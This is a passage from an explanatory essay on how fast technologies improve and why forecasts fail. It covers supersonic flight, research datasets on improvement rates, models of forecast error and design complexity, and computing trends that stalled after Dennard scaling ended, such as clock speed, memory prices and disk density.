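Demand for speed levelled off, but that doesn't prove passengers had enough of it. When jets replaced propeller airliners around 1960, they cut the flying time across the Atlantic by nearly half without raising the cost per seat, and passengers switched within a few years. But few would pay several times the fare to fly supersonic, and drag kept the cost of supersonic flight high. Most travellers preferred to spend their money on more trips or longer ones.

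Several organisations are working on supersonic flight again. In January 2025 an experimental aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic flew faster than sound, and that October NASA first flew its X-59, designed to turn the sonic boom into a quieter thump. Boom has orders and options for about 130 of its planned Overture airliner, which would carry 60 to 80 people at 1.7 times the speed of sound. It would be slower than Concorde, taking about three hours to cover 5,600 km. In December 2025 Boom announced that it would also sell gas turbines based on its engine to power data centres, partly to raise money for the airliner. As of October 2026, no airline offers supersonic flights.

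### Where computing levelled off too

Demand for travel kept growing while demand for speed levelled off. Schäfer estimates that travel by car, bus, train and aircraft rose from 1,400 km per person in 1950 to 5,500 km in 2000, and that the world total rose about ninefold, from 3.6 trillion to 33 trillion passenger-kilometres, or 4.5 per cent a year. Computing capacity grew far faster, but this does not show that people's appetite for computing is endless and their appetite for travel is limited.

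Sales of personal computers and smartphones have stopped growing. Companies shipped about 365 million personal computers in 2011 and about 260 million in 2023. Smartphone sales peaked at about 1.47 billion in 2016 and were about 1.24 billion in 2024. Once nearly everyone who wants a phone has one, sales depend on how often people replace them. If five billion people each replace their phone every four years, makers sell 1.25 billion a year, and cheaper chips alone will not change that number much.

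Higher prices can still reduce sales in such a market. In *Demand Destruction*, the newsletter writer techstock01 quotes a forecast from the research firm IDC that smartphone sales would start to fall in early 2026, by 6.8 per cent from a year earlier, as memory became more expensive. The writer adds that these sales are lost for good, because people who put off replacing a phone do not buy two later.

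Total computing kept growing because each new device did more and because much of the work moved to data centres. The work done in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while sales of personal computers fell by about a quarter. Video, online search, cloud storage and later AI all used computing that users never saw. People have limited time to spend on phones and personal computers, just as they have limited time to travel, but a data centre can do more work for each person without taking up more of their day.

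### Can anyone know that demand has no ceiling?

People who predicted a limit to demand for computing usually set it far too low, as when Hartree thought three machines would be enough for Britain. Those who extrapolated demand for speed overestimated it. Past elasticity is an uncertain guide because it describes the uses people found at past prices, and the next price cut may or may not make a new use possible. In 1987, for example, nobody could have measured the demand for streaming video.

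A forecaster can still ask whether using more of a product takes more of the buyer's time, as it does with flying but not with most computing. In 1970, this would have been a reason to expect computing to grow more than air travel, although forecasters could not have used it to estimate how much more.

No industry's revenue can outgrow the economy for ever. Suppose an industry starts at 1 per cent of an economy that grows by 5 per cent a year. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5 and prices falling by 30 per cent a year, its revenue would grow by about 20 per cent a year, reaching a tenth of the economy in 17 years and the whole of it in about 35. At 7 per cent a year, the rate at which chip research grew, its revenue would take more than a century to reach a tenth.

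## What predicts how fast a technology improves?

Comparing chips with airliners and reactors helps explain why computing improved so quickly, but these are only a few technologies, chosen because we already know how each one turned out. Several research groups have collected records for dozens of technologies, from beer to laser diodes. These records let us check whether other technologies that share the distinctive features of chips also improved quickly.

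### Measured and inferred rates

Nagy and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with a similar collection of 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the rest include household goods, foods, energy technologies, computer hardware and gene sequencing. Christopher Magee's group at MIT tracked performance, such as an engine's power per kilogram. The group sorted devices into 28 *domains* by the job they do and the branch of science they use.

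All of these rates come from measurements. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) covers 1,757 domains, which contain 97 per cent of the US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. But its rates are inferred from the patents, because long series of measurements existed for only about 30 domains.

These studies usually measure improvement as the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost or performance, called the *log rate* here. A log rate of 5 per cent is almost the same as ordinary growth of 5 per cent a year, but a log rate of 36 per cent means that performance grows by about 43 per cent a year. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the log rate, so a log rate of 0.36 gives 1.9 years. Magee's domains have log rates from 3 to 65 per cent, so their doubling times range from 23 years to 13 months.

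Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list the measured rates for Magee's 28 domains and two more, next to rates inferred from patents by a method described below. A selection:

| Domain | Measured log rate | Doubling time | Log rate inferred from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 65% | 1.1 years | 38% |
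| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | 48% | 1.5 years | 34% |
| Memory chips | 43% | 1.6 years | 45% |
| Processor chips | 36% | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 2.1 years | 102% |
| Gene sequencing | 29% | 2.4 years | 12% |
| Passenger aircraft | 12% | 5.7 years | 6% |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7.3 years | 16% |
| Combustion engines | 6% | 12 years | 12% |
| Electric motors | 3% | 22 years | 8% |

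Twelve of the 30 domains have measured log rates above 25 per cent. Ten of the twelve store, process, transmit or read information, counting medical scanners and gene sequencing. The other two are light-emitting diodes, which are semiconductor devices, and 3D printing. None of the nine domains that generate, store, carry or convert power exceeds 15 per cent. This fits Whitney's distinction between devices that carry information and machines that carry power. Electrical telecommunication is an exception, improving at a log rate of only 14 per cent between 1858 and 1983.

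### Solar modules and gene sequencing

Farmer and Lafond compare the prices of three energy technologies. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no lasting trend, and after inflation coal costs roughly what it did in 1890. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into use in the late 1950s, but the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants generally rose by a factor of two or three, while solar modules became much cheaper. Their price fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after inflation.

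The comparison leaves out the rest of a solar installation, which has become cheaper more slowly than the modules. The result is still striking for an energy technology. Since 1980 module prices have fallen by about 10 per cent a year, halving about every seven years. That is slow compared with chips, but the trend has lasted for decades, so the total fall is large.

Gene sequencing improved much faster. In Farmer and Lafond's data, its cost fell at a log rate of 84 per cent, more than halving every year, while the transistor's log rate was 50 per cent. Triulzi and Magee give only 29 per cent for sequencing, but their series runs from 1970 to 2004, and machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once began to replace the older method only in the mid-2000s. Over ten years, a rate of 29 per cent gives a 19-fold gain and a rate of 84 per cent gives a gain of more than 4,000-fold.

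Neither technology is entirely separate from computing, since most solar cells are slices of silicon and sequencing machines depend on image sensors and computers. But both show that technologies other than computers can improve quickly for a long time.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat technological progress as a *random walk with drift*, a process that moves in one direction on average but receives a random push each year. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

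y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n,

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is the random push, called noise. The usual method is to draw a line through all the past data, and it treats any departure from the line as temporary. In a random walk, a push has a lasting effect. If a silicon shortage makes solar modules more expensive, the forecaster starts from the new, higher price and does not expect the price to return to the old line.

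To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong because new pushes accumulate, or because the estimate of the drift was wrong. If K is the typical size of a yearly push, the expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from the accumulating pushes, and τ²/m from the error in the drift, which a longer record reduces. The fraction in front allows for the fact that K is also an estimate. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

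| Forecast horizon | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 16 | Record of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which forecast past data using only earlier data. Because most of their records were short, they based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes, and they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. Errors also shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 to 16 years, as expected if trends are fairly stable.

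For forecasts of more than 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted. This evidence is weak, since few of the records are long enough to test such forecasts, but it matters here because a bold extrapolation looks at least ten years ahead.

### Why steep trends can be easier to forecast

Technologies that improve faster also have larger random shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that K, the typical size of a shock, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the log rate of improvement. This makes it harder to forecast how much a technology will improve, but not always when it will reach a given level. Dividing K by the log rate gives the time that a typical shock gains or loses, which is about half a year for the transistor, a year and a half for solar modules, and four years for primary aluminium.

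The transistor's cost also fell unusually steadily. At a log rate of 50 per cent, Farmer and Lafond's rule predicts yearly noise of 0.40, but the transistor's was 0.24. If a forecaster had a long record and each year's random shock was independent of the last, the typical error after ten years would be a factor of about two, while the trend would have cut the cost by a factor of nearly 150. For aluminium, the trend would cut the cost by about 18 per cent and the typical error would be almost 30 per cent, so the noise could easily hide the trend. This helps explain how a forecast as steep as Moore's could be useful even though it missed by a factor of two.

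Solar modules lie between these extremes. Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would probably keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, with a 5 per cent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast for 2030 was about $0.15 a watt in 2013 dollars. In 2024 Chinese factories were already selling modules for about $0.10 a watt, although overproduction had pushed some of the factories into losses. The forecast was too cautious, but the price was well within its stated range.

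The model describes how reliable trends are without explaining why some are so much steeper than others.

### Design complexity

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) propose that how fast a technology improves depends on how much its parts affect each other. They imagine a product made of many components, each with its own cost. An engineer picks a component at random and tries a new version, which changes the cost of that component and of the others that depend on it, d components in all. The engineer keeps the new version only if the total cost of those d components falls.

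If each component affects only itself, d is 1. Suppose a component's cost is a fraction c of the maximum, and a new version is equally likely to have any cost from zero to that maximum. The chance that the new version is cheaper is then c, so one attempt in two succeeds at half the maximum cost, and one in ten at a tenth. If d is larger, several random new costs must add up to less than the old total. The chance of success is then roughly proportional to the d-th power of the cost, so progress slows much sooner.

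After a large number of attempts, t, the model gives

cost ∝ t^(−1/(d* × γ)).

Here γ is the difficulty of improving a single component, and it is higher when cheap versions are rarer. The *design complexity*, d*, equals d if every component affects the same number of others. Each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/(d* × γ)). With γ = 1:

| Design complexity, d* | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
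|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

Industries often report that unit costs fall by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles, which corresponds to a d* of 3 if production is a fair measure of attempts.

In this model, the number of components does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. In Whitney's comparison, a microprocessor and an airliner each had about 3 million parts, so the difference in how fast they improve must come from how strongly the parts affect one another or how hard each part is to improve.

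Components differ in how many others they affect. A component that is hard to change directly may still improve when an engineer changes another component that affects it. Each component has an easiest route to improvement, and in the long run the component whose easiest route is hardest limits the whole product and determines d*. A product with one such bottleneck improves in bursts, while a product with many equally hard ones improves steadily because their chance improvements average out. This may be one reason transistors have improved steadily, since a chip consists of millions of similar parts.

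The model makes the simplifying assumptions that engineers try changes at random, that they learn nothing from earlier attempts, and that the connections between components never change. It is also hard to test, because nobody can measure γ separately or count attempts. McNerney and colleagues suggest stand-ins for attempts, such as cumulative production, research spending or time, but researchers disagree about which is best.

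### Adding the benefit of scale

McNerney's formula relates cost to attempts, whereas Moore's law relates progress to time. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, connect the two by assuming that inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. The more ideas there are, the more combinations inventors can try, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. All technologies draw on this common stock. For each domain, the log rate of improvement is

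log rate = A × (1/d) × K.

In this formula, K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas (not noise, as it was for Farmer and Lafond), d is the number of components that a change affects, and A is a *scaling exponent*. The exponent is the percentage change in performance for a one per cent change in an important dimension, such as transistor size.

For chips, A is about 3, because under Dennard's rule halving a transistor's dimensions gives eight times the computation from the same area. Combustion engines also improve with size, because a larger engine loses a smaller share of its heat through its walls, but their A is at most about 1. Basnet and Magee note that chips improved about seven times as fast as engines. If scaling accounts for a factor of three, interactions between parts would have to account for a factor of a little more than two.

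This gives the scale-down benefit a number that one can compare across technologies, but two technologies are too few for a proper test, which Basnet and Magee say needs reliable scaling exponents for at least ten domains with different rates. They did test the part of the formula about interactions. In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), they took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 domains and counted six words that tend to appear when inventors describe parts interfering with each other: prevent, undesirable, requirement, fail, disadvantage and overcome. Relative to their length, aircraft patents used these words the most and patents for computed tomography (CT) scanners used them the least.

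The inverse of the word count had a correlation of 0.56 with the measured improvement rate, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about twice in a thousand times. Basnet and Magee recalculated the correlation on 20 random selections of 14 domains, and it was always between 0.41 and 0.81. Because the selections overlap, this mainly shows that the result does not depend on one or two unusual domains.

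The evidence supports the view that complicated designs improve more slowly, but a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation in rates. Some of the rest may come from scaling, which the test left out, and some from the crudeness of the measure. Gene-sequencing patents contain so many chemical formulas that Basnet and Magee had to leave them out. Superconductors had almost as few interaction words as CT scanners, but improved only about a quarter as fast.

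### Predicting the rate from patents

Patent data can also predict how fast a technology improves, without any theory of design. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found a correlation of 0.76 between a domain's improvement rate and the average number of citations its patents receive in their first three years. Triulzi and colleagues later found that *centrality* is a better predictor. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it, and its centrality is scored from 0 to 1 by comparison with randomly rearranged versions of the citation network.

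Across 30 domains, the average centrality of a domain's patents had a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of its improvement rate. Singh and colleagues used the same 30 domains to fit the formula

log rate = e^(6.22 × X − 4.97),

where X is the average centrality, and then made a small correction for working with logarithms. A centrality of 0.5 gives a log rate of about 16 per cent, and 0.6 gives about 29 per cent.

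The formula gives an average improvement rate of 19 per cent across all 1,757 domains, with 83 per cent of domains below 25 per cent. Only 201 domains improve faster than chips, whose rate is taken to be 36.5 per cent. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications, a category that contains only a tenth of all domains. The twenty fastest domains all involve software, and the fastest is software for managing networks, at 228.8 per cent. The slowest is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9 per cent, and candles are nearly as slow.

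The inferred rates are much less certain than the measured ones. In Triulzi and Magee's list, only 21 of the 30 inferred rates are within a factor of two of the measured rate, even though the method was trained on these domains. For electronic computation, the inferred rate is three times the measured one. An error of a factor of two is serious because, over ten years, a log rate of 20 per cent gives a sevenfold gain and one of 40 per cent gives a 55-fold gain.

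The software figures are the least reliable, because none of the 30 measured domains is software and the fastest of them improved at 65 per cent. A log rate of 228.8 per cent means a nearly tenfold gain every year and about a nine billion-fold gain in ten years. Even if the rate is read as an ordinary annual percentage, the ten-year gain is 150,000-fold. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely measured software over long periods, and without such measurements nobody can check a figure this large. It is reasonable to conclude that software patents resemble those of fast-improving technologies, but not that network software improved six times as fast as chips.

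Centrality may also be a result of fast improvement rather than a cause. Singh and colleagues suggest that central technologies may benefit from advances elsewhere, but also that inventors in other fields may make more use of technologies that improve quickly. Centrality could help a forecaster in either case, but it would help explain the rate of improvement only in the first.

### Does time or production drive progress?

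Moore's law relates progress to time, while Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. If production grows exponentially, the two give the same forecast. For example, if cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, and it doubles every two years, then cost falls by 20 per cent every two years. A chart of cost against time cannot show whether experience or something else caused the fall.

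Nagy and colleagues tested several such laws with hindcasts and concluded, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, and that Wright's law is only slightly better. A forecaster can therefore use either, but the difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology, because extra production speeds up progress only if production is a cause. Causation may also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper.

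A few studies have tried to separate the effect of production experience from trends unrelated to production. Singh and colleagues cite research on military products in the Second World War, which found that the two contributed about equally to the fall in costs. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) covers 18 products in the United States, including cars, refrigerators and personal computers. Products based on faster-improving technologies spread faster. The underlying technologies kept improving at the same pace after most buyers had the product and its spread slowed.

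Woo and Magee's result counts against the idea that rapid market growth drives improvement. It is weaker evidence against Wright's law, because the share of households that own a refrigerator differs from the number of refrigerators made, as people replace old ones and factories sell abroad. Production probably contributes to progress in some technologies, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to computing.

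Research effort poses a similar problem. Basnet and Magee cite a finding that domains with more patents did not improve faster as evidence that technical characteristics matter more than spending. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the improvement rates they inferred. But patents are a rough measure of effort, and comparing domains cannot show how fast one domain would have improved with less money. Chips, for example, would very probably have improved more slowly if research on them had not grown 18-fold.

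### What the datasets leave out

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and maize, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. This is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the middle of the record could not have known which ones to drop. Their hindcasts therefore probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it would have been at the time. The original 66 were not a random sample either. They were chosen mainly because somebody had published data on them, and people are more likely to keep long records of technologies that succeed.

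Researchers also choose the measure of performance after the fact. Magee's group measured aircraft by passengers multiplied by speed, which gives a log rate of 12 per cent. Larger cabins, as well as faster engines, raise this measure, and the series ends in 1975. Speed alone, tracked to the present, would show almost no improvement since the 1960s. Cost data understate improvement when quality rises, as with television sets, because the price of a set does not reflect its better picture.

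The group also fitted its trends only to record-breaking results, so years without progress may have little effect on the fitted rates. Its series for hard disks ends in 2003, for processor chips in 2006 and for electronic computation in 2007, so the measured rates for computing come almost entirely from the years before Dennard scaling ended.

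## Which trends in information technology stalled?

Several trends in computing have slowed sharply since Dennard scaling ended. The clearest case is clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Intel's processors went from 16 megahertz (million steps a second) in 1985 to 2 gigahertz (billion) in 2001, a rise of about 35 per cent a year. At that rate, a processor in 2025 would have run at about 2,700 gigahertz. The fastest desktop chips reach about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

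### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Dennard scaling ended because leakage kept engineers from lowering the voltage any further. Figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) imply that leakage grows about tenfold for every 80-millivolt reduction in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on.

In one example from 2005, the best threshold voltage for a 1-volt circuit was about 180 millivolts. Shrinking by another factor of 1.4 would have lowered it to 130 millivolts and multiplied the leakage current by about 4.5. Leakage in a well-designed chip already used about 30 per cent as much power as switching, so designers stopped lowering the threshold. They then had to keep the supply voltage up too, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply is close to its threshold. The supply voltage had fallen from 5 volts to about 1.3 since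 the mid-1990s, but it hardly changed from then on. The Shape of Code adds that significant current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate once that layer was less than about seven atoms thick.

Clock speeds had also been rising faster than Dennard's rule allowed. They doubled with each generation instead of rising 1.4-fold, partly because designers split the work into shorter steps. As a result, heat per unit of area rose about 30-fold in about 20 years. Intel's first 32-bit processor used about 2 watts in 1985, and its fastest desktop chips used more than 100 watts in 2004. Engineering samples of Tejas, the planned successor, used about 150 watts at only 2.8 gigahertz, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 36*. Intel cancelled Tejas in May 2004 and turned to chips with two processors.

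Even then, the industry's roadmap was slow to change. Charts reproduced in Gropp's *Lecture 15* show that the 2006 edition predicted a 20-gigahertz clock by 2012, with growth of almost 18 per cent a year. Editions from 2007 to 2011 cut the growth rate to about 8 per cent, and the 2012 edition cut it to 4.3 per cent. Most fast chips in 2012 ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, so some of the best-informed engineers in the world had overestimated clock speed by a factor of five or more. They had correctly predicted how fast a transistor could switch but had not allowed for the heat from a billion of them.

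### Many cores and specialised chips

Chipmakers could still fit more transistors on each new chip, so they used them to build several processors, called *cores*, side by side. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, and they use less energy because slower circuits need less voltage. But programmers have to divide the work between the cores. If a share s of a program has to run one step at a time, n cores speed it up by a factor of

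1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that must run serially limits the gain from adding cores. If that part takes 10 per cent of the running time on one core, 64 cores make the program 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Time on the ground limits the gain from a faster aeroplane in the same way.

*A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) reports that processor speed on standard tests grew by about 52 per cent a year from 1986 to about 2002, by 23 per cent in the first years of multicore chips, then by 12 per cent, and finally by only 3 per cent. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) cites an estimate by Bill Dally of Nvidia that the slowdown came sooner, with growth closer to 5 per cent a year after 2004. But Nvidia sold graphics chips as an alternative to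 ordinary processors, so Dally had a commercial reason to be pessimistic.

The 3 per cent rate did not last either. On the Geekbench 6 test, one core of Apple's M1 chip from 2020 scores roughly 2,350, and one core of its M5 from October 2025 scores roughly 4,200. That is a gain of about 12 per cent a year, although some of it comes from special circuits for matrix arithmetic.

Specialised circuits have helped far more in work that consists of many similar calculations. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use since 2015, runs neural networks by doing 65,536 small multiplications in each clock cycle. Hennessy and Patterson report that it was 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor and more than 80 times as energy-efficient. An 80-fold gain takes more than ten years at 52 per cent a year. But a designer can remove the overhead of a general-purpose processor only once. After that, a specialised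 chip improves only as fast as its parts and design.

### Memory, disks and the cost of a transistor

Other trends slowed at different times:

| Trend | Earlier change per year | Later change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, desktop processors | +35% (1985–2001) | +2 to 3% (2004–24) |
| Speed of one processor core | +52% (1986–2002) | +3 to 12% (since about 2011) |
| Price of DRAM per gigabyte | −36% (average, 1957–2020) | −12 to −15% (2010–20), then a steep rise |
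| Hard-disk density | +41% (average, 1957–2015) | +8.5% (2012–25) |
| Density of static memory | +29% (2015–20) | about +3% (2020–25) |

A DRAM chip stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, which is harder to shrink than a transistor because it must hold enough charge for the chip to read. After the slowdown that Bergal found from 2010, the construction of AI data centres caused a memory shortage. In February, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecast that contract prices would rise by 90 to 95 per cent in a single quarter. In August, TechSpot (2026) reported that memory prices were back at 2007 levels and cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that they had risen more than 400 per cent since the start of 2024. If prices had kept falling by 36 per cent a year after 2007, memory in 2026 would have cost about a five-thousandth of what it did in 2007.

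The shortage will probably end. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that quarterly price rises will shrink to between 0 and 5 per cent by late 2027.

Hard disks went from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1957 to a trillion in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*. At the same average rate, they would have reached about 31 trillion by 2025, but *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, IBM, 2026) puts the figure at about 2.1 trillion. The magnetic grains that store each bit had become so small that ordinary warmth could flip them. Manufacturers can make the grains from a material that is harder to flip, but then the disk needs a laser to heat each spot as it writes.

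Seagate first shipped drives of this kind in quantity in 2025, 23 years after it demonstrated the idea, as DSHR's Blog's *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025) notes. DSHR's Blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) suggests that they could speed up progress significantly. Seagate's own schedule, as described by the supplier Horizon Technology, is more modest, rising from 4.4 terabytes per platter in March 2026 to 5 in late 2027 or early 2028, or roughly 7 per cent a year.

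The cells of static memory, the fast memory on the same chip as the processor, did not shrink between TSMC's N5 process and N3E, the main version of the next generation. They measured 0.021 square micrometres in both, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). WikiChip Fuse estimated that moving an imaginary chip of 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in static memory, from N5 to N3 would shrink it from 56 to 44 square millimetres but raise memory's share of the area from 22.5 to nearly 30 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that the N2 process reduced the cell to about 0.0175 square micrometres, a reduction of only 17 per cent in about five years.

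Engineers disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Patel and Ahmad (2022) argued that shrinking transistors had begun to cost more, and that Moore's law was dead in economic terms. Hennessy (2020) said the decline in cost was only slowing, and Intel maintained through the 2010s that its cost per transistor was still falling. At a conference in 2023, Google's Milind Shah presented figures showing no decline in cost per transistor since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2011.

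TSMC's N2 process fits about 15 per cent more transistors into the same area than N3E, so a transistor becomes cheaper only if the price of a processed silicon wafer rises by less than that. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports have put them at about $20,000 a wafer for N3 and $30,000 for N2. If those are right, the buyer pays about 30 per cent more per transistor. TSMC has few rivals at N2 and can charge well above what a wafer costs to make, so part of the disagreement about transistor costs is over whether to count the manufacturer's cost or the customer's. For the customer, the price per transistor has probably stopped falling.

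### Why delay improved less than capacity

The rate at which computers transfer data has improved much more than the delay before the data begins to arrive. In a 2004 article, Patterson compared disk drives from 1983 and 2003. The newer one transferred data 143 times as fast, but the delay had fallen only to an eighth of what it was. He found similar gaps for memory, networks and processors, and concluded that in the time bandwidth takes to double, delay improves by no more than a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

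Adding a second line or a second chip can double capacity, but it does not shorten the distance a signal has to travel. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a message from London to New York and back takes at least 56 milliseconds. A spinning disk has moving parts, so it has the same kind of limits as an aircraft. At 7,200 turns a minute, the right spot takes 4.2 milliseconds on average to come round. Flash memory, which has no moving parts, cut the wait to about a tenth of a millisecond, but it still costs several times as much per bit as disk storage.

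### Products that never caught on

In 1970 AT&T began selling the Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen and camera, in Pittsburgh for $160 a month. It expected a million sets to be in use by 1980, but there were never more than about 500. A digital Picturephone call used about as much line capacity as a hundred ordinary calls, and customers could see only the few other people who had one. Video calls became common decades later and at a lower price, when people already had a screen, a camera and a fast connection for other reasons.

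Magnetic bubble memory, developed at Bell Labs in the 1960s, stored bits as tiny magnetised spots that moved through a thin film. In the late 1970s many people expected it to replace disks, and Texas Instruments and Intel both sold it. Most manufacturers gave up within a few years because disks and ordinary memory chips became cheaper so quickly. IBM also spent more than a decade on superconducting switches, which have to be kept extremely cold, and ended the programme in 1983. Both technologies had to beat the silicon that would be on sale when they were finished, so anyone who extrapolated chip progress correctly would have advised against them.

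### Thinking machines and machine translation

Some early researchers in artificial intelligence expected major advances far too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

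Simon and Newell made their chess forecast without knowing how much searching a champion's game required, and they were generalising from early successes on small problems. In 1957 a program by Alex Bernstein of IBM looked at about 2,400 positions in eight minutes, or five a second. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, looked at about 200 million a second. That is a 40-million-fold gain, which is what 40 years of growth would give at 55 per cent a year, the rate that Nordhaus measured for computing power. The close match is partly luck, since Deep Blue used special chess chips. Ten years of growth at 55 per cent would have given only an 80-fold gain. Still, someone in 1958 who knew how much searching was required could have got the date about right.

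Machine translation also stalled. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought that translation in important fields might be achieved within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and most of the funding ended. Useful general translation arrived some forty to fifty years later, once researchers had large collections of translated text and methods for learning from them. Cheaper computing was necessary for this, but not sufficient.

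### The internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

The most expensive error came from a measured trend, the growth of internet traffic. In the late 1990s WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998.

The mathematician Odlyzko examined the claim with Kerry Coffman, a colleague at AT&T's research laboratory. They found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the public was first getting online, but had roughly doubled each year before and after. Over four years, traffic that doubles annually grows 16-fold, while the claimed rate would produce a 25,000-fold rise. AT&T competed with WorldCom, so its researchers were not neutral, but later traffic figures supported their findings.

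Telephone and network companies laid tens of millions of miles of fibre in the United States, and by 2002 they were using less than a tenth of it. The false growth rate was only one cause of the excess. Investors were eager to lend, and adding spare strands was sensible because digging a trench costs much more than the glass in it. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, which raised its capacity more than a hundredfold. Network planners had therefore overestimated the growth in traffic and underestimated the growth in each strand's capacity. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. The spare fibre later carried video and cloud computing cheaply, which helped customers but not the people who had paid for it.

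### Did other trends make up for the stalled ones?

A dollar bought more computing almost every year even as these trends slowed, because engineers often found a substitute. When they could no longer raise the clock speed, they added cores, and when programs could not use more cores, they built specialised circuits. Flash replaced disks where delay mattered. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* describes how the chipmaker AMD bonded extra memory on top of its processors after static memory stopped shrinking. Forecasts that computing would keep getting cheaper therefore stayed accurate for longer than forecasts of the clock speeds and disk densities that had made it cheaper.

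The end of Dennard scaling did not prove Licklider and Taylor wrong, because they projected the cost of processing rather than clock speed. This only partly defends the early extrapolators, since a broad enough measure will always include whichever trend happened to survive. Stine's speed curve also combined different kinds of vehicle, but no new kind of passenger vehicle took over after the jet.

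The substitutes are also improving more slowly for most purposes. Applying Dennard's rule every two years would make each operation about 66 per cent more energy-efficient every year, but the leading AI chips have improved by about 40 per cent a year. Annual speed gains for programs that must run one step at a time have fallen from about 52 per cent to 12 per cent at best. Better software can fill some of the gap. Hennessy and Patterson cite a matrix multiplication that ran 62,000 times as fast after programmers rewrote it from Python to suit the chip, but they call the example exaggerated, and such a rewrite is hard to repeat.

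Forecasters can sometimes check whether a substitute for a stalled technology exists, because laboratories may demonstrate it years before it goes on sale. They had demonstrated the disk density of 2025 by 2012, and the current density of magnetic tape 16 years before tape of that density went on sale in 2022. Lauhoff and Shahidi see no workable alternative to flash, disk and tape within the next ten years. In processors, extra cores and specialised circuits were the earlier substitutes, and both depended on a growing supply of cheap transistors. Transistor density is now on course to double only about every ten years, so most of the extra transistors for the next substitute will have to come from buying more silicon.

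## Could anyone have known in 1970 which extrapolation to trust?

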